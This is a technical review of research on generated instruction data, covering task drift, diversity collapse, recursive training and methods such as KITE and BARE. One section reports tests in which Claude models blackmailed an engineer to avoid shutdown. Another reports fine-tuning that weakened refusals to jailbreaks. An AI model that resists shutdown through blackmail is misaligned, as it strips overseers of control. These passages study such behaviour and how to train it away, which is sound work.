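The researchers then fine-tuned a speech model with half a billion parameters on about 90 hours of Chinese speech, and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether its audio output followed new instructions. Besides constrained rewriting, the full method used GPT-4o to filter out drifted rewrites and added copies of the recordings with altered pitch, speed and volume, each paired with a matching instruction.

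| Training | Estimated drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 34.5% |
| Free rewrites, no filter | about 40% | 51.0% |
| Full method without the filter | about 15% | 48.9% |
| Full method | about 5% | 56.4% |

Accuracy did not consistently rise as drift fell, although the researchers call the pattern monotonic. Cutting drift from about 40% to 15% went with a 2.1-point fall in accuracy, and only the filtered version beat the model trained on free rewrites. The first two fine-tuned versions also differ in the variety of their instructions and in the altered recordings, so their scores wouldn't establish the effect of drift even if the version with less drift had scored higher.

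The better evidence is that the full method scored 7.5 points higher with the filter than without it. The model had more training data without the filter, so a shortage of examples can't explain the lower score. But the filter probably also removed rewrites that hadn't drifted. Out of 1,000 constrained rewrites, about 154 would have drifted. The filter kept about 615, and if 5% of those had drifted, it discarded around 123 rewrites that had drifted and 262 that hadn't. Some of those 262 may have been poor instructions for other reasons, so removing them could also have raised the score.

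A less strict filter produced most of the gain. On one of the three tests, accuracy was 57.3% without a filter. Filtering by GPT-4o's confidence scores alone kept 72.3% of the rewrites and raised accuracy to 63.8%. Also having GPT-4o vote repeatedly on borderline cases kept 61.5% of the rewrites and raised accuracy to 65.4%.

Leaving out the constrained rewriting lowered average accuracy to 51.8%. That result concerns both failures, because the constraints add variety and also reduce drift.

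The full method had a higher average score than free rewrites because it did better on pitch, speed and volume, but it did worse on instructions about emotion (42.6% compared with 50.0%). The researchers suggest that free rewrites mention emotion too often at the expense of other attributes. The altered recordings may also have shifted the training towards the three properties they covered. A developer of an audiobook reader might reasonably prefer the model trained on free rewrites, despite its lower average, because it follows instructions about emotion better.

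Fine-tuning on free rewrites raised the model's accuracy, as judged by Gemini, by 16.5 points, but human ratings barely improved. Twenty listeners rated how well the model followed the requested style at 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for the model without fine-tuning and 4.16 for the full method. The automatic test may have overstated the benefit of the drifted data.

### Answers from one model or several

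Data can also be narrow because a single model wrote all of it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared data from one model, several models and people. They kept the instructions from the roughly 15,000 human-written examples in Dolly and replaced the answers. In the single-source versions, one Llama 3.1 model wrote every answer. In the multi-source versions, four models of similar size from different developers each wrote some of the answers. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on every dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter version only on the human answers and those from small models.

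The experiment used the same instructions throughout, so it tests the variety of responses and can't show what happens when the instructions themselves become less diverse. Mixing models also mixes their styles and safety training, as Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge, so it changes the content of the responses as well as their diversity.

The main measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on human-written answers and the diversity of its own answers in wording and meaning.

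| Source of the training answers | Perplexity on human text | Diversity of wording across answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 55.1 | 0.955 |
| One small model | 11.04 | 53.7 | 0.957 |
| Four small models | 6.88 | 53.0 | 0.953 |
| People | 4.34 | 52.1 | 0.968 |

Training on one model's answers made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at predicting human text, and training on four models' answers made it better. This is good evidence that answers from several models are a closer substitute for human writing than answers from one.

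The evidence about variety is weaker, and the comparisons across answers used samples of only 100. The small model's answers were no more varied in wording with four sources than with one, and the differences in variety of meaning weren't statistically significant. The 70-billion-parameter model's wording did vary more with four sources, especially when large models had written the training answers (61.7, compared with 57.2 for a single large source).

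Schaffelder and Gatt also found that the original Llama models had higher perplexity on the answers of models trained on several sources. They interpret this as a wider range of outputs, but high perplexity doesn't show variety, because the same strange answer given every time would also have high perplexity under the original model.

### Fine-tuning can correct a model that is too uniform

Single-source data may make a model narrower, but fine-tuning itself doesn't have to. In the experiments that Skobelev and colleagues ran on surveys and programs, it corrected both models that were too uniform and models that were too varied. If a source gives answer *i* with probability $p_i$, the chance that two independent answers match is

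$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose people choose equally among four answers, while a model gives one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each. The chance that two independent answers match is 0.25 for people and 0.52 for the model. The ratio is 2.08, so the model has roughly half as many effective answers as people do.

Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model can't have a very different chance of a match from its target if it has learned the target well:

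$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

Here *p* is the target distribution and *q* is the model's. As the divergence approaches zero, so does the gap in diversity.

In the survey experiments, about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring the median ratio within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Smaller datasets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On the US General Social Survey, one model started at 0.99, close to the human level of 1, and rose to 2.22 after training on a small number of answers, then recovered. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred good examples could therefore make a well-calibrated model more repetitive.

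A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. If 70% of people say yes and 70% of a model's answers are no, the two have the same diversity but opposite opinions. Skobelev and colleagues checked for this with total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterward, so the content of the answers improved along with their diversity.

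This all depends on the training data coming from the people the model should resemble. The theorem holds for any target distribution, including a collapsed one. If 90% of a generator's answers to "Name a US state" are California, a model that learns those answers perfectly will also answer California 90% of the time. More data of the same kind would only make the model match the generator more closely.

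### Lighthouse keepers

However, a model can repeat something far more often than its training data does. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of the request "Write a story". Half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

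At least one of 11 words, which also included "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Some of these are ordinary words, but at the rates found in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, at most about 5% of 640-word passages, the average length of the stories, would contain any of the 11.

To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The words were rare in its pretraining data. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, about 3,000 (3.8%) contained at least one of them. The share was 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% among the preferred responses in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. It reached 20.4% in a set of instructions that each combine several constraints, the kind of data that methods such as Evol-Instruct produce.

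Even in the post-training stories, "Elias" appeared only 53 times per million words, compared with 2,428 times in the generated stories. Training seems to have greatly amplified a small pattern. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content that are common in the other stories, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe choice. Typicality bias in the preference ratings could also contribute.

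The tracing is correlational, since nobody retrained OLMo 3 without the 3,000 stories. Another model may have written many of those stories, in which case their lighthouses would be a result of the same tendency rather than its cause. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a dataset by averages. A developer who found an odd pattern in 4% of the examples would probably consider it harmless, and a judge that graded the model's stories one at a time might miss the repetition.

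### Refusing harmful requests

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and a test of helpfulness wouldn't reveal it. Schaffelder and Gatt gave their models 886 harmful requests and 1,120 prompts that disguised such requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. A Llama model rated each response from 1 (a refusal or a safe answer) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the share of responses to the disguised requests that scored 4 or 5.

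| Source of the training answers | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Four small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
| One medium model | – | 21.9% |
| Four medium models | – | 28.8% |
| One large model | – | 30.1% |
| Four large models | – | 50.8% |
| People | 54.5% | 48.4% |

Fine-tuning on each of the datasets made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Using four source models instead of one reduced the damage when the source models were small, but increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but did not test, that larger models have more elaborate ways of refusing, and that mixing these gives the fine-tuned model conflicting signals.

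Similarity to the model's own writing doesn't explain the pattern either. The 70-billion-parameter model lost the least safety when it trained on its own answers, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost the most.

Human data, the most varied of all, caused the largest rise in seriously harmful responses to undisguised requests. After training on it, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of such responses rose from 1.3% to 47.2%, compared with 3.9% after training on data from one small source and 2.1% after training on data from four. However, many of those responses were useless, such as a list of 52 almost identical tips for stealing from an office. On a separate five-point scale for writing quality, the human-trained model averaged 2.8, while the models trained on generated answers averaged 4.9.

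These harms were measured, though a single model judged both safety and quality. The results don't show that more varied data is generally safer or more dangerous. Developers should repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning, even on data as ordinary as recipes.

### Judging other models' work

Developers often use a fine-tuned model as a judge, so its biases can spread to the next dataset. Schaffelder and Gatt had their models compare news summaries written by different models and by people. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model chose its own summary in 80% of comparisons and the human one in 5%.

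Its self-preference score, the gap between its own summaries and the average of the others, was 0.258. The score fell to 0.193 after training on one source, 0.159 after training on four, and −0.013 after training on human answers. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores followed the same order, and the difference between one source and four ranged from 0.007 to 0.053, depending on the size of the source models.

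After training on human data, the smaller model chose summaries from every source, including people, between 49% and 51% of the time. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that the human data eliminated the model's bias, but the model may instead have stopped comparing the summaries. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first summary would also have chosen each source half the time.

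When the same model rated summaries one at a time, it still scored human ones 0.44 points lower than the others on a five-point scale, so it had probably not become impartial. Self-preference in these ratings was very small even before fine-tuning, at 0.12 points. Using several sources therefore improves judging modestly at best, and the benefit depends on how the developer asks the question.

### Good behaviour outside the test

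Training data can match a test so closely that the test stops being informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional tests in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such tests.

The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on responses that resisted the temptation. In a second, very different training set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in an ordinary conversation.

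| Training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that resist | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also explain the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same explained responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce its misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered many other situations. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of that audit, although it was trained on only about 1/28 as much data as the model trained on the largest set of dilemmas.

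The two datasets differ mainly in content. The advice data has a different setting, a different person in trouble and longer ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure which dataset was more varied, so the comparison can't show that diversity caused the better generalisation.

Two of their other experiments come closer to separating the effect of content from that of variety. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each prompt to sound more natural and to avoid common patterns, such as users who introduce themselves by name. It then rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without the prompt rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error, but without the response rewriting it was 19%. At least on these tests, improving the responses mattered far more than making the prompts less repetitive.

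The other experiment used reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the user's messages fixed and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Behaviour on the tests improved faster, though the gain was small. This is the study's best evidence that diversity helps, but some of the new system prompts also made the task harder by describing situations in which a harmful request might seem acceptable, and the tool descriptions made the task look more like the tests.

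Other off-topic material also helped. Training on generated documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

These results complicate the idea of an on-task ratio, because an example's resemblance to a particular test can be a poor guide to its relevance. A judge that compared each example with the test would accept the dilemmas and reject the advice and the stories as drift. If the target task is good behaviour in general, that would be the wrong choice, because training on the advice and the stories generalized and training on the dilemmas didn't.

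The evidence is limited because it all comes from one company's models and training methods, and the audits cover a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. That fits their argument, but the two models differ in many other ways.

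### Bias that an average conceals

Generated data can also widen the gap in a model's accuracy between groups of people while its overall score stays the same or rises. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on human-written biographies, had it generate new ones from their opening words, and trained it further on the results. After one round, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 42.1 to 42.0, and its accuracy at identifying people's occupations rose slightly, from 80.1% to 80.8%. But a measure of the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies rose from 13.2 to 15.8.

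The same measure had already risen from 10.3 to 13.2 when the model trained on the human biographies, so generated text wasn't the only cause. Both increases are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, added deliberately biased examples to real data, in shares from 5% to 50%. After fine-tuning on biographies, Llama-3.1-8B identified men's occupations more accurately and women's less accurately. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, and the increase was larger for men in most versions.

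In a separate experiment on cultural bias, shares of 10% and 20% improved performance on loosely related tasks but worsened it on tasks such as detecting misogyny. A developer who looked only at the average over all tasks could have missed the decline.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict from the data. In one version, the prompts for generating biographies contained no cues about gender. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions, yet this version produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the biased data raised the salaries the model recommended for women and lowered those for men.

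Instruction expansion could plausibly amplify biases in the seed instructions. If every seed for a hiring assistant describes engineers as men and nurses as women, the generator may copy the stereotype into thousands of new instructions, and a requirement for more detail may make the stereotype more explicit. But neither study tested this. Proskurina and colleagues trained on generated biographies, and Li and colleagues mostly wrote the bias into their prompts. Testing it would require expanding matched sets of biased and balanced seeds and comparing the models trained on each.

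Drift could do similar damage that hasn't been measured. A model trained on meeting-summary instructions that repeatedly include a request for key metrics might add metrics when nobody wants them, or invent them when the meeting had none. Zoom's experiment measured the opposite problem, a model that ignored new constraints after training on one fixed instruction. It didn't count unrequested additions. A developer could check for these by giving the model plain requests and recording what it adds.

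## Do the failures grow when each model writes the next model's data?

Repetition and drift can grow from one model to the next, but they don't have to. The risk is greatest when a developer discards the older data in every round, or keeps training the same model to prefer its own answers. In experiments where developers kept the original data and restarted from the same base model, there were small losses or small gains rather than losses that grew each round.

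In most of the methods described so far, the generator never changes, even if it rewrites its own text. Geng and colleagues point out that this differs from training on the results. This section covers the second case, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on generated data, has that model write the next dataset, and trains another model on it.

Suppose a generator is nine times as likely to start an instruction with "Summarise" as with "Translate". Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 81 to 1. The odds stay the same in every batch if the generator is fixed, but they rise to 6,561 to 1 if a new model learns them and the developer samples from it at the same temperature.

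### How rare instructions disappear

Rare material can vanish even without this sharpening. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. Models lose rare material early on, and later their output resembles the original data very little and often varies much less.

The simplest case is a model that learns the exact proportions in its training data and then writes a dataset of the same size. If one kind of instruction occurs once among several thousand, it has a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset through random sampling alone. Once absent, it can't return, because the next model isn't trained on it. The chance that it has disappeared after five rounds is 73%, compared with 0.2% for a kind that started with 20 examples.

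The expected share of each kind of instruction stays the same from one model to the next, since the kinds that survive by luck become more common. But any single chain of models will eventually produce a dataset with only one kind.

Total collapse may be very far off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that the expected number of rounds before it happens is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred originally. A developer who runs five rounds with thousands of instructions should therefore lose only the rarest ones to sampling error. Sharpening is a faster danger than sampling error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperature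 among the settings that remove rare events from generated text.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved a related result for a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Each round estimates a mean and a variance from *n* samples, then draws *n* new samples from the fitted curve. The variance eventually shrinks to zero, which resembles diversity collapse, while the mean wanders from its starting point, as in drift. With 100 samples per round, the mean typically moves about 0.3 of the original standard deviation in ten rounds. The variance takes roughly *n* rounds to disappear, according to Suresh and colleagues.

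Their language-model experiment had less dramatic results. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Perplexity on real text rose when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses these runs, describes a sharp rise within one generation and then a plateau. For the version of the experiment in the 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues put the plateau at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity.

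Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably exaggerated the repetition because it looks for highly probable continuations. But every generation continued passages from the original text, which may have limited the drift.

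### Replacing the data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues assume in their proofs that each model trains only on data from the model immediately before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the developer keeps the original data and adds each generated dataset to it.

They used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between *d* inputs and an output. The original data has *T* examples with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each fitted model then labels the same number of examples, with fresh noise, for the next model. After *n* rounds, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

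$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

If the developer replaces the data each round, every round adds its full error to the errors inherited from earlier rounds. If the data accumulates, the labels from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set, so their noise moves the fit 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. Over any number of rounds, the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the full squared error of one round.

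The table below shows the errors with 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1. The middle column shows a compromise in which the developer discards old data but generates a larger dataset each time, to match the size of the accumulated one.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.146 |
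| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

Generating more data slows the growth in failures, but only keeping the old data stops it. This works even though the original examples make up only 1% of the total after 100 rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories in each round with the previous model's output increased the error on held-out stories, and did so faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Adding the output to the existing stories kept the error level or reduced it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed reference set and didn't require human-written text.

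But a bounded error doesn't guarantee variety. In a similar experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the generated faces still became less diverse. They kept varying in major features such as gender, while details such as glasses disappeared. A set of instructions could lose its unusual requests in the same way while its average score hardly changed.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the result on accumulation, because it reports that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* also applies it to performance that stays worse than it would be with real data alone.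 In the table above, the error under accumulation levels off at 64% above its starting value, which is collapse by the second definition but not by the first.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic for pretraining, because existing web data remains available when new models are trained. Replacement is more plausible in instruction tuning, where a developer could easily discard last year's generated instructions and have the latest model write a new set. If the developer also discarded the original human-written examples, their situation would match the worst column of the table.

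### KITE: five rounds of instruction tuning

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* applies these ideas to instruction data. The July 2026 paper introduces KITE, a method that starts with human-written training questions and repeats five steps.

1. The current model answers its training questions, and a statistical model estimates which skills it lacks.
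2. It writes 2,000 new questions aimed at the weak skills.
3. A program selects 500 of them by measuring how uncertain the model is about the answers.
4. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checks the model's answers and corrects the wrong ones.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on the human-written questions and all the generated ones so far. The result writes the next round's questions.

The targeting comes from an experiment in which training on ordinary generated data made Llama-3-8B better at some skills it was already good at, such as maths questions about money, and worse at some it was weak at, such as algebra and scheduling. The researchers call this a polarisation of competence. The average score would not have shown it, since a comparable baseline's score on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, fell only from 78.3% to 78.0%.

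The skill estimates are rough. A language model labelled each question with the skills it requires, and no expert checked the labels. The statistical method then assumes that a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time if it has all the required skills, and 10% of the time otherwise. When a question tests a single skill, each correct answer therefore multiplies the odds of mastery by 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, 51 correct answers to 100 such questions would give a 99% probability of mastery, and 49 would give 1%. Some of the polarisation may just be small changes that this calculation magnified.

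#### Sampling less obvious words

When KITE writes questions, it changes the probability $q(v)$ of each token *v* according to its rank $r(v)$, which is 1 for the most probable token, 2 for the next, and so on:

$$q_\alpha(v)\;\propto\;q(v)\,r(v)^{\alpha}.$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.75. If three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the formula changes them to 68.6%, 21.6% and 9.8%.

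Like a high temperature, the formula makes nonsensical tokens more likely. It multiplies the weight of the token ranked 10,000th by 1,000. In the earlier temperature example, it would raise the share of nonsensical tokens from 1% to about 93%, compared with 54% at a temperature of 1.5. Real distributions presumably have much thinner tails, or the sampling settings cut them off.

#### Selecting questions by uncertainty

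To select questions, the program has the model answer each one ten times and compares the answers' embeddings. It builds a table *A* of their similarities, gives more weight to answers that the model considers probable, and scales the table so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. The uncertainty score is

$$U=-\log\operatorname{tr}(A^2).$$

This is the logarithm of a weighted Vendi score of order 2, so $e^U$ is an effective number of different answers. The program discards the lowest and highest fifths of the scores. The idea is that a low score means the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong, and a very high score means the question is too hard for the model.

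The published formula may not distinguish these cases well. It measures distances between answers relative to the median distance for the same question, so ten answers that differ only in wording can score as high as ten that disagree completely.

#### Results after five rounds

The researchers tested KITE on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and four reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Every synthetic method added 500 questions per round to the same human data, and gpt-5-mini checked all the answers. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen-3-4B.

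| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 71.10% |
| Human data and questions modelled on a few examples | 71.20% |
| Human data and Self-Instruct questions | 71.45% |
| Human data and questions aimed at weak skills (CDS) | 71.79% |
| Human data only | 71.92% |
| Human data and generated text with some tokens edited (ToEdit) | 71.98% |
| Human data and KITE questions | 72.86% |

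Adding Self-Instruct questions to the human data lowered the average for all five models, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. KITE gave the highest average for every model, 0.7 to 1.0 points above the average with human data alone.

These differences are small. On MATH, KITE's one-point lead over human data with Qwen-3-4B is five questions out of 500. The researchers consider the gains on GSM8K reliable because every model's gain exceeds the variation between its three training runs, but they don't claim a significant gain on GPQA. The consistency across models is more convincing than any single score, although all five were evaluated on the same tests.

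The researchers also removed parts of KITE one at a time, using Llama-3-8B.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 45.2% |
| Without rank-based sampling | 44.9% |
| Without weighting answers by probability | 44.6% |
| With token-level uncertainty instead | 43.9% |
| Without targeting weak skills | 43.2% |

Removing the targeting lowered the average score by 2.0 points, while removing the sampling formula lowered it by only 0.3. Without targeting, the model scored slightly below its initial average of 43.45%. CDS, which targets weak skills but doesn't select by uncertainty, scored 44.57%. Most of KITE's benefit on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from choosing what to ask about, rather than from making the wording less predictable.

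#### Does KITE prevent collapse?

KITE's main experiment couldn't have produced a severe collapse, as the researchers acknowledge, because they kept the human data in every round. They also restarted from the same base model, so damage could pass to the next round only through the questions. They tested whether a model's own questions add anything to human data. They report the baselines' benchmark scores only after the fifth round, so readers can't tell whether the harm from Self-Instruct grew or was there from the start.

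They ran KITE for nine rounds on Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy rose on every benchmark in every round, but the gains shrank. In another experiment, they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on encyclopedia text it had generated. Perplexity on real text rose with each generation when they sampled at a high temperature. It stayed stable when they used KITE without targeting. The rise in perplexity is better evidence of a failure that compounds, though it concerns ordinary text rather than instructions.

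The results are also harder to interpret because an outside model, gpt-5-mini, corrected the answers, so each round added knowledge that the small model lacked. The researchers reply that the other synthetic methods had the same help, and several still did worse than human data alone, so the corrections can't be the whole explanation. But KITE deliberately picks questions that the small model is unsure about, where it can learn the most from a stronger model's answers. The gains might shrink or disappear if the small model had to supply its own answers.

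The researchers didn't repeat the skill diagnosis after training with KITE, and they didn't measure the diversity or on-task ratio of its questions, so it isn't known whether KITE reversed the polarisation or kept the dataset varied.

### Do a model's habits grow stronger?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the common expectation that any quirk in a model will grow once the model trains on its own output. They tested seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness and a superstitious belief in luck. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

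They fine-tuned a model on a few examples to give it one of the traits, had it answer a set of prompts, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. They repeated this for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later counted as amplification.

Most traits stayed level or faded. With enough data, one persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Some traits did grow, but their growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. The belief in luck grew when the researchers started with 24 examples, but faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle when they started with 26. When they reran cases of amplification with new random seeds, the amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the model with the original trait, and in 1 of 170 runs that retrained that model too.

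Training on free-standing documents instead of answers gave a similar result, and traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated, and one model ended up writing mostly emojis.

These results are consistent with the mathematics of model collapse, although they contradict the expectation of steady amplification. In the simple sampling model, an idea's expected share stays constant even as rare ideas disappear, so a trait's average strength can hold steady while the answers lose variety.

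Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training, in which each cycle trained the model to prefer the previous cycle's answers to the initial model's. When they continued from the latest model, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed coherent. When they restarted from the initial model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. Each continued cycle pushes the model further in the same direction, whereas a fresh copy of the initial model can only imitate the previous cycle's model, usually imperfectly.

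The model's word choices also became less predictable at first as the trait grew. So a model can move steadily away from its original behaviour without becoming repetitive, which is closer to drift than to diversity collapse.

The experiment used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and it measured attitudes rather than skills. More importantly for instruction data, the models in the question-and-answer experiments wrote only the answers. The prompts came from a fixed set, so they couldn't drift or become repetitive, as they can when a model also writes the next model's instructions.

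## Which methods keep generated instructions varied and on task?

There is no good evidence that any single method prevents both task drift and diversity collapse. Changing the generator or planning its topics in advance can add variety, and filters can remove off-task instructions, but fixing one problem often makes the other worse. Developers will usually have to combine a method that adds variety with a separate check that the instructions fit the target task.

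### Drafting with a base model

Instruction tuning and preference training both reduce variety. A base model has had neither, so it should write more varied drafts, but it is worse at following directions. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses both base and tuned models.

1. The base model gets a short description of the task and three examples, followed by a marker that opens a new example. It continues the text with an example of its own.
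2. An instruction-tuned model edits each draft separately. Its prompt asks it to correct errors and remove ambiguity without changing the theme.

In one draft, 45 pupils need buses that hold 23 each. The base model answers that one bus is enough because the rest can use the school's van. The editing model adds that the school has no van and changes the answer to two buses.

In the main test, each method started from three examples and generated 1,000 school maths problems with solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on them and tested it on 500 GSM8K questions. Lower similarity between the generated problems means more variety.

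| Training data | Average cosine similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 70B | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Base Llama 70B | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned drafts, edited by the same model | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Base drafts, edited by instruction-tuned Llama (BARE) | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned drafts, edited by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base drafts, edited by GPT-4o (BARE) | 0.302 | 35.8% |
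| 1,000 real GSM8K problems | – | 26.6% |

BARE with GPT-4o doubled the accuracy obtained with the instruction-tuned model's data, but most of that gain came from the editing. GPT-4o's edits to the instruction-tuned model's drafts raised accuracy by 13.0 points without changing their diversity. (The paper also reports 22.4% for the unedited drafts, which would make the gain 8.4 points.) Using the base model's drafts instead added another 5.0 points, or 4.4 with Llama as the editor. These last two gains equal 25 and 22 questions out of 500, so they are modest evidence that variety helped.

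The method is unnecessary when enough real examples are available. When the researchers increased the number of real examples and showed the generator three at random in each call, the instruction-tuned model caught up at around 100 examples. A developer who can collect 100 real instructions may therefore get the same benefit by rotating them through the prompt.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On coding questions, the base model copied phrases from the examples, so its output was less varied than the instruction-tuned model's. On medical questions, the base model's drafts, edited by GPT-4o, gave 63% accuracy and the instruction-tuned model's data gave 73%, but the test had only 100 questions.

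The researchers' closest measure to an on-task ratio is how often GPT-4o failed to pick out one generated example from among three real ones. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time. GPT-4o failed 44% of the time with the base model's maths problems and 64% after it had edited them, so the drafts were noticeably unlike real problems, and editing only partly corrected this.

### Fine-tuning the generator on ten examples

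An older method targets task drift instead. In *Ada-Instruct*, Cui and Wang (2023) argued that Self-Instruct produces short, easy instructions even when its examples are long and difficult. Given ten programming problems as examples, GPT-4o failed to write problems longer than 100 tokens.

To solve this, they fine-tuned an open model with 13 billion parameters on the ten examples, so that it learned to write similar instructions. They trained it on the examples 25 to 40 times and chose a version that had learned them without memorising them completely. This model wrote thousands of instructions, a filter removed those with very similar embeddings, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. They then trained a fresh copy of the open model on 10,000 of the resulting pairs.

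| Benchmark | Before training | Self-Instruct | Evol-Instruct | Ada-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.3% | 47.0% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 28.7% | 30.8% | – | 48.7% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 3.9% | 5.8% | – | 8.8% |
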